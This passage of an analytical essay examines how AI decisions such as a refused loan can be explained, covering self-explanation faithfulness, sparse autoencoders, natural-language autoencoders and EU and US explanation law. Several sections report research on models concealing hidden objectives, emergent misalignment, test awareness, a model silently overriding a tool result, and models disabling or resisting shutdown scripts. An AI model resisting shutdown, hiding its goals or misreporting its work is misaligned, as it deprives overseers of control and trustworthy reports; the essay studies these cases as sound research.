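If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, they deliver 6 of the 20 points available, so the score is 0.3.

Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The evidence also fits a weaker reading, in which the same learned associations shape both a model's decisions and how it talks about them, without the model inspecting its own decision process.

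Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that after reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong about what the model would do in a similar case. In one dilemma, carrying straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 carried on, and said that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, again choosing the option that would kill the men.

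In a task about predicting people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education, but no more likely when they differed in a protected characteristic (sex, race or age). This is some evidence that misleading explanations mostly come from models' difficulty in describing complicated judgments, not from hiding bias. It doesn't rule out hidden bias in the loan models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, because religion had only a small effect there, and an average over many comparisons can easily obscure a small effect.

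Results are worse outside tidy datasets. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Two Qwen models' explanations did not help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

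The choice of predictor matters too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human users as well as language models, but most of this work uses only models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict correctly without using the explanation if it would give the same answer itself. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues do, removes some of this effect, but it doesn't show how much a refused applicant would learn from the explanation.

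Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a test of faithfulness, but a false explanation can also predict a model's answers. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the one will correctly predict its answer to 47 + 28, as would someone who knows that it actually uses two paths. A false explanation that predicts well may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but not for someone who wants to know what happened inside the model.

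### The case for behavioural science

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) compare a language model to an unfamiliar organism that people trained but did not design. They argue that experiments with prompts are the behavioural science of that organism, and they reject the ranking suggested so far, in which behaviour is a substitute for better access to the model.

Holtzman and Tan base part of their case on past discoveries. Researchers discovered by prompting that models can learn a task from a few examples, that they do better at mathematics when told to think step by step, and that they may fail to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B". Holtzman and Tan think interpretability has mostly confirmed hypotheses people already had. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders are unreliable.

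Prompt science tests falsifiable claims about a model by changing its prompts, whereas prompt engineering searches for whatever wording gets the best result. Changing an input is a causal intervention, just as ablation is, and a model's output probabilities are as objective a fact about it as its weights. In some ways models are better subjects than people, because a researcher can repeat an experiment on the same model with one word changed. The method also works on models of any size, and it uses the kind of input the model was trained to handle, so it avoids the unnatural internal states that ablation and steering can create.

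A model's behaviour can even be evidence of the method it uses. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, far better than other shifts. It could also decode a cipher that it had trouble encoding. A system that applied the general rule should do about equally well with any shift. The pattern of errors is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 was not applying the general rule, and it suggests that the training data influenced its performance. This evidence was gathered without examining the model's internals. Williams and colleagues recommend this kind of study, which looks for behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms in edge cases and failures.

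Trivial changes to a prompt's wording can change the model's answer, which is the usual complaint about prompting. Holtzman and Tan argue that this sensitivity makes prompts harder to engineer but more informative to study. A comma that people think is meaningless may affect the answer because the model has learned that it predicts something. If a comma in the covering letter can turn an approval into a refusal, the risk officer has learned something important about the model. Holtzman and Tan also argue, much as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do about the full trace, that an explanation can be completely faithful without being useful.

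This is a strong case, and for the risk officer it may be decisive. Thousands of paired applications can show how the model treats debts, late payments and migrants, with far less work than tracing a single refusal. But two of the claims go too far. The addition study did more than confirm what behaviour had suggested, because correct sums don't reveal the two parallel paths that produce them. Holtzman and Tan also say that language models have no observer effects, which is no longer safe to assume. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model's awareness of being evaluated among the limits on what its alignment tests can show. A lender's auditors would have to make their test applications indistinguishable from real ones.

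Holtzman and Tan see prompting and interpretability as complementary, like behavioural psychology and neuroscience. In their view, prompting finds the anomalies and internal methods help explain them.

### Identical behaviour, different reasons

Even perfect knowledge of a system's behaviour may not show why it behaves that way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It talks as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

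Someone could in principle replace the lender's model with a table that lists every possible application alongside the model's output. No behavioural test could distinguish the two, because the table would give the same counterfactuals, influence scores and stated reasons. Dennett's intentional stance would also apply equally to both. But the model might produce its output by comparing debts with income, which the table can't do because it only matches text.

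If a reason is a fact about which inputs the decision depends on, the model and the table refuse the applicant for the same reasons, since both would approve the application with debts of 9,000. But if a reason is a fact about the process between input and output, their reasons differ. The table's entry is "refuse" because the model refused when someone filled in the table, so a full explanation of the table's decision has to explain the model's decision too.

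One objection is that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 500-token applications has about 2,350 digits. Any system that fits in a computer has to use regularities in its inputs, so good performance on new cases is evidence that it has learned some.

That rules out the table but not the general point, because compact systems can also reach the same answers by different methods. For example, carrying the one gives 95, and so does combining a rough sum with a last digit. Holtzman and Tan cite research in which small networks learned different strategies for the same kind of arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face.

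If two systems agreed on every possible application, no applicant would have reason to prefer one to the other. But auditors can test only a sample. Two models might agree on all 2,500 test applications and disagree on the next one, because one compares debts with income and the other reacts to the word "overdue". Retraining both on the same few hundred corrected decisions could also affect them differently, teaching the first a new limit on debt and the second only to ignore that word.

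## Whether features reveal what behaviour does not

Auditors can't test the lender's model on every application, so features would help if they showed something that further testing would miss. Until 2025, researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how well they reproduced activations and how well their labels scored, and neither measures whether features reveal anything that testing doesn't. Several teams then compared features with simpler methods on practical tasks.

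### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task that they expected to suit features. They used the activations of a Gemma 2 chat model to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Many of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and the test included jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. Some harmless prompts looked harmful because they quoted a dangerous request, but they only asked the model to put it in capitals.

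The team compared sparse probes, which use the values of 1 to 50 features, with a baseline dense probe, a linear classifier that uses every entry of an activation. They expected the dense probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. They expected the sparse probes to work better on new jailbreaks because they were limited to a few meaningful concepts.

Instead, the dense probe generalised better and was almost perfect even on new kinds of prompt. Sparse probes with five or more features were almost perfect on familiar kinds but did worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

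Features helped the team find that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the dense probe, since it could otherwise have learned to rely on the formatting.

### More than a hundred tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, because a single task might be a bad choice. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Most experiments used activations from Gemma-2-9B. They also made the tasks harder by training on very few examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, corrupting some training answers, or testing on a different kind of text.

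With 113 tasks, some feature will beat the baseline on at least one by luck. To account for this, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on a set of validation examples. They then added sparse probes, which use features, to the options and checked whether results improved on examples not used to make the choice. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose features for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Features gave no overall advantage in the harder conditions either.

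In one of the failures, the task was to say whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the autoencoder had a feature for that phrase. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was inactive on the French phrase. A regulator who used an "immigration" feature to examine covering letters in several languages could miss mentions of immigration for the same reason.

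The result also depended on how strong the baseline was. Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for features when a probe combines information from all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse probes that did this, features beat the baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the baseline a good way to combine tokens, that share fell to 8.7%.

### Steering against prompting

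Both studies tested detection. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested control, by trying to make Gemma models include a given concept in their answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that got zero on any of them, such as one that only repeated the word "coffee", scored zero overall.

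Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, and steering with a feature scored about 0.17. Features also did badly at detecting concepts, averaging about 0.70 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. A much simpler method, which takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't, scored about 0.94.

Later work explains part of the steering result. *AxBench* chose each feature by its label, which usually describes the text that activates the feature, not the words it promotes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov instead selected features by their effect on the output. This raised scores two- to threefold and made features competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Nguyen and colleagues found that features were better than the alternatives at detecting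 personal information in text, but worse when all the text was in English. These results make features look more useful as tools, but neither shows a general advantage.

### What the comparisons do not test

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the detection experiments provide little evidence about whether features are correct. Even an autoencoder that divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not beat a dense probe, because a probe learns from examples of what it has to detect. Marks thinks the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, and they might not, even if the concepts are good.

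A reader of the DeepMind post added that a model's concept may differ from the benchmark's. Suppose the lender's model classes people with several small debts as distressed, although most of them repay. A probe trained on repayment records would learn to detect actual distress. A feature that matched the model's mistaken concept would score worse against those records but be far more useful for explaining why the model refused someone. The reader suggested testing whether features predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

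DeepMind's researchers replied that the negative results had accumulated, and that if features were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives. They also thought the size of the gap on harmful intent suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts, though they acknowledged that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent.

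The harmful-intent result is also not evidence that behaviour is enough, because the dense probe, which did better, reads activations too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which DeepMind's team published in December 2025, describes a case in which looking inside the model helped but features did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was also unusually good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented being tested from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They found that direction without an autoencoder, and features did no better. The direction might also have contained something that promotes bad behaviour, which DeepMind's team thought unlikely but worth checking.

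### Searching for a hidden motive

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Features should be more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, and Marks and colleagues at Anthropic designed an exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden defect. It first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which are systems that score another model's answers during training. One of the invented biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams, who knew none of this, had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour.

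Three of them succeeded. The team that failed was the only one limited to sending the model prompts and reading its answers. This supports the idea that behaviour alone is sometimes not enough, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals. Marks later listed the exercise among cases where a simple baseline worked well, because searching the training data by meaning could find the incriminating documents. An auditor of the lender's model might have no such documents to find, because if the model had learned to rate migrants as less trustworthy from scattered hints in millions of texts, no single text would state the rule.

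### A toxic persona

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with security holes made it give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated this effect by comparing the model's features before and after such training. They picked out the features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with them one at a time.

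The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers labelled it "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made such answers rarer. These results are much better evidence than a label alone, because the interventions worked in both directions and in models trained on different kinds of bad data. In some models trained on a mixture of good and bad data, the feature was already more active even though the researchers' behavioural test found no misalignment.

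The explanation is that narrow training had strengthened a character the model had already learned from its training texts. This was partly visible in behaviour, since some retrained reasoning models wrote about having a "bad boy persona". Simpler tools can also reproduce part of the result. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found directions for traits such as "evil" by contrasting activations from prompts that encourage a trait with those from prompts that discourage it, and used the directions to predict and limit changes of character during training. But someone has to think of a trait before writing the prompts. OpenAI's comparison of features suggested that a persona was involved without researchers having to guess it first.

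### Turning activations into text

Features can only suggest ideas that are in the dictionary, and someone still has to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training makes this loss as small as possible:

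$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so they left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

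The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and some early versions began producing gibberish as their scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which by itself gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor relied on the text's meaning and not on a private code in the choice or order of words.

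### Replies in Russian

The best evidence for the method comes from a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" was probably not the cause, because the verbaliser had already described the user as a Russian speaker at earlier tokens, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four more conversations, each with a different language, where the verbaliser's descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the reply began.

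The model seemed to focus excessively on the user's "real" native language, which suggested that someone might have translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. Training on these pairs would teach a model to detect signs in English text that the writer's native language was different. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this translation mistake.

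Behavioural testing made some of the progress here. Swapping one drink for another showed that vodka was not necessary, but it did not show what else to look for. The verbaliser's text suggested what to look for, and the training data then independently confirmed it.

### Editing the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the text described something that affected the model's output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the verbaliser's text at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the text to describe a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two results to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the couplet, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half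 the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text in this test contained the word "mouse", so steering may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text, without adding any number, and steered the model with the edited text. It gave odd numbers much more often than it did after steering in a random direction. This is stronger evidence, although the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

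### False claims in the text

The verbaliser also makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it reported a reference to a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation, and found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the verbaliser's output.

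People can check claims about a passage by reading it, but this doesn't work for claims about what the model has inferred, which are the ones that would add to what behaviour shows. In safety tests, the text produced by the method described the situation as a test far more often than the model did. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that the text did so 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned any suspicion, and 26% of the time on a popular set of programming problems. For real conversations with users, the figure was under 1%.

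Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers changed how test-like the situations were. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, and steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested raised or lowered it, as expected. These results support the comparison between tests and real use, but they do not show that 26% is the true rate. On one test, about blackmail, the measure was lower than the share of cases in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test.

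The researchers then returned to the model with the hidden motive and had an AI agent investigate it. According to Anthropic, an agent with the new method found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without the method, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Features did not help, because they pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, rather than the idea that connected them.

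This is the most direct evidence that an internal method can reveal what conversation with a model does not, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the verbaliser may have drawn out this knowledge. If so, its text could name the right motive partly because of what the verbaliser had already learned, and not only because of what the activation represented.

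### From readable text to an explanation

Suppose the verbaliser takes an activation from the end of the refused application and outputs "recent migrant, unstable work, refusal likely". Anyone can understand this text, and the reconstructor can rebuild most of the activation from it, but a text can meet both conditions without explaining the decision.

A false statement can improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the text and found that removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the passage did more damage than removing an unrelated false one. A claim that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage concerns Korean history. Similarly, "recent migrant" might improve the reconstruction because the activation represents irregular work, which the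 reconstructor associates with migrants.

Even a true statement would show only that the information was present, not that the model used it. The missing fifth to two fifths could also matter more to the decision than its size suggests. Because the verbaliser is a large network, nobody can tell which part of the activation led it to write a given phrase. It could infer the likely refusal itself, as a human reader of the application might. A feature's value is easier to trace because it comes from a short calculation on the activation.

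The regulator could test whether the move from abroad mattered by editing the text. If changing "recent migrant" to "lifelong resident" and steering with the difference turned the refusal into an approval, while an equally strong random change did not, that would be some evidence that it did. Leaving the move out of the application would test the same thing more simply, without a verbaliser. The text is most useful when it mentions something that nobody had thought to leave out of the application.

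### Suggesting a cause and establishing it

Where these studies succeeded, they mostly found a possible cause. Features revealed the formatting in DeepMind's prompts and the toxic persona in OpenAI's models, and the verbaliser suggested where the Russian replies came from. There is now fairly strong evidence that internal methods are good at finding possible causes, but not that they are always needed. Kantamneni and colleagues used features to discover that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong answers, and that AI-written texts in another dataset more often ended with a full stop. They then found both problems with an ordinary linear probe too.

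Confirming a cause is harder, and the results are more mixed. Steering with the toxic persona feature gave good evidence of a cause, while editing the verbaliser's text gave weaker evidence. The explanation for the Russian replies became convincing only when researchers found the faulty data.

An arithmetic problem shows how much these methods can reveal about a single decision. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the disagreement. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that result. The text also referred to deception, but only at the wrongly reported answer, not before it, so the researchers did not read this as a plan to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the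 model read the problem, and when it answered, it attended more strongly to them than to the tool's 492.

This is a credible explanation of one answer, and the model's words alone would not have provided it. But the case was unusually easy to explain, because the prompt was short, the right answer was known, and the number could have come from only two sources. The explanation also doesn't show why the earlier result outweighed the tool's. None of these studies gives a comparable account of a decision like the refused loan, where many facts could each have contributed and there is no correct answer to check against.

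### New priorities

After the harmful-intent results, the team at DeepMind, one of the laboratories that had invested most in features, gave research on autoencoders a lower priority. By December 2025 the team had replaced its main goal of completely reverse-engineering networks with what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a concrete problem, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, including methods that don't require examining the model's internals.

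In one of DeepMind's examples, behaviour was enough to explain the model's decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a test environment that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team told it that being shut down took priority over the problems, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even after this instruction, so the same behaviour may have a different cause in another model.

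Anthropic changed its interpretability priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Both laboratories have moved away from complete decomposition, but Anthropic argues that examining models' internals has become more necessary.

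Some safety researchers see the change as giving up. They think that judging interpretability by its performance on tasks rewards quick gains and discourages the curiosity that leads to deep theories. One critic asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. DeepMind's team accepts that part of the field should pursue basic science, but thinks researchers already favour it too much because they enjoy it. The team also replies that tasks can test understanding, since a researcher who claims to know why a model does something can test that claim by predicting the result of a new experiment.

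Critics of practical tests have a point when the decisions are about people. A detector that flagged unfair refusals with perfect accuracy would come first in any comparison of methods, but an applicant would still not know why they were refused. A task can also fail to measure what it was meant to measure. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could do well on a benchmark but miss real deception. Practical tests are still researchers' main protection against explanations that are merely plausible, and several early results in favour of features did not hold up against a better baseline. For the refused loan, a suitable test would be to use the features to predict which untried changes to the application would reverse the decision. Features would pass if these predictions were more accurate than those of someone who had seen only the application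 and the model's previous answers.

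## What the law and affected people ask of an explanation

Features could predict what the lender's model will do better than any other method without giving the applicant the explanation the lender owes them. What the lender owes depends partly on why explanations matter to people and partly on laws that barely address the inside of a network.

### Transparency of what, and to whom

People who ask for a transparent model can mean several things. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rule by which the whole system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware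 it used.

The lender's engineers can read the code and every weight, but they may not know what rule the weights implement. Features are meant to supply this functional knowledge, and an attribution graph supplies some of it for a single run.

Run transparency also covers errors in the input data, which features don't reveal. Suppose a clerk typed the applicant's debts as 41,000 instead of 14,000. The features would respond correctly to 41,000, and even a flawless account of the network would trace the refusal to heavy debts. The applicant could catch the mistake only by seeing the number the model received.

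Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021) argues that a system is opaque to a particular person, and that people in different roles need to know different things about it. Zednik used Marr's levels of analysis to sort their questions. Someone subject to a decision mostly wants to know what the system did and why, and facts about its inputs and outputs can answer that. A developer who has to repair the system needs to know how it works and where to change it.

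On this view, features are mainly for developers. It is less clear whether regulators need them too, because an unlawful influence on a decision may be one that nobody thought to test for.

### Why people deserve explanations

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right to an explanation on informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent their interests and values to the people deciding about them and to further those interests within an institution. Vredenburgh discusses Catherine Taylor, whom the Red Cross turned down for a job because a background report wrongly listed a drug charge. Someone in Taylor's position can fight the error only if they learn what the decision was based on.

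For a refused applicant, self-advocacy can mean learning what to change before applying again, or contesting the refusal, correcting a mistake and holding someone responsible. Who is responsible depends on what went wrong. If the credit file was wrong, the fault may lie with the agency that supplied it. If the model mistook a seller of distressed leather jackets for a borrower in financial trouble, the developer should fix the model. If the model correctly applied a harsh limit on debt, the applicant's complaint is with the lender's policy.

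The consumer organisation BEUC makes a similar argument in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), quoting the legal scholar Margot Kaminski. She observes that people need to see errors if they have a right to correction, and need to see which factors went into a decision if they have a right against discrimination. The same explanation may not serve both purposes.

Lenders can object that explanations help people manipulate their applications. An applicant who learns that the model would accept debts of 9,000 could repay 5,000, or could move 5,000 to a relative's credit card for a month. Only repayment makes them a safer borrower. But the lender can check for such transfers, and the objection is a weak reason to hide factors that really affect repayment. If applicants could get a loan just by avoiding the word "overdue", the lender would have a stronger reason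 to fix the model than to keep the word secret.

### European law on automated decisions

In the EU, the best-established right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

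These rules still apply when a lender buys its scores from another company. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It was less clear how much a person could learn about the score. Courts in Amsterdam and Austria required disclosure only of the weights that a system gives to factors across all cases. An adviser to the CJEU thought people should also get the reasons for their own result.

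The CJEU gave a fuller answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must enable the customer to challenge the decision.

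According to the Swiss site datenrecht.ch, the judgment rules out both bare formulas and step-by-step detail, because the person has to learn which of their data the company used and how. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. But a complete attribution graph looks much like the step-by-step detail that the court rejected.

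A company that claims its model is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. An applicant might therefore never see the evidence behind an explanation, even if a judge does.

Górski doubts that technical explanations help consumers at all. Lawyers in earlier studies were unsure how to interpret the output of tools such as SHAP. Judges justify a ruling with facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, and nobody expects them to report the "neuron firing patterns" behind it. Górski thinks the right to explanation should cover the same kind of justification.

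This is a good reason not to send applicants raw technical output. But a justification can't replace an accurate account of the decision, because the CJEU asked for the principles "actually applied".

Consumer loans also fall under a more specific law, the Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) gives consumers the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of their creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for a review. Górski points out that this right is easier to invoke than the GDPR's, because the assessment only has to *involve* automated processing.

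The directive also limits what a lender may consider. Under Article 18(3), the assessment must use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. If the model gave weight to the applicant's move from abroad, the lender could be breaking this rule even if it explained the decision well.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the supplier to make such a system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. The system's instructions must also describe, where applicable, any capabilities that help to explain its output. The article does not require the supplier to identify features.

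*Article 86* of the EU AI Act sets out the duty to the applicant. It covers decisions that a deployer, such as a lender, bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this one applies even when the decision is not solely automated.

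### When Article 86 applies

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, the main duties, including Article 13, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The delay to high-risk duties covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended rules on starting dates, gives a general date of 2 August 2026 and no exception for Article 86. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

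Few people may be able to use Article 86 yet, however, because the Omnibus also changed Article 111(2), the rule for existing systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the AI Act now applies to its operators, including deployers such as lenders, only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. This covers every high-risk system in use in December 2026, so on a literal reading Article 86 is in force but does not yet bind the companies that use these systems. Public authorities are a partial exception, because systems intended for their use must comply by August 2030 in any case.

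The literal reading of the exemption, under which it covers Article 86, seems stronger than a narrower one. Article 111(2) refers to the whole regulation and expressly preserves the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. If legislators had also wanted to preserve Article 86, they could have named it there. A court could still read the exemption more narrowly, because the Omnibus's preamble describes it as sparing suppliers additional requirements and certification, which has little to do with explaining a decision to someone.

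Article 86 also covers only high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, and the provision that makes those systems high-risk has been postponed to December 2027. A company could use this delay to contest a request for an explanation, though one could reply that Article 86 refers to the annex directly and so does not depend on the postponed provision.

The civil liberties group ECNL warns in *AI Omnibus* that the exemption gives suppliers a reason to rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the deadline. If the literal reading is right, Article 86 also would not apply to those systems until someone significantly redesigned them.

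The date hardly matters for the refused applicant, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead of Article 86 in credit scoring, and BEUC reads the GDPR as replacing Article 86 wherever the GDPR's own right to explanation applies. The date matters more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after looking at an AI system's ranking. The recruiter may have used enough judgement that the decision does not count as solely automated, so the GDPR's right might not be available.

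### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

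Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

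The commentary also describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can find the principal reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the refused applicant's score comes from three factors, and higher scores are better.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
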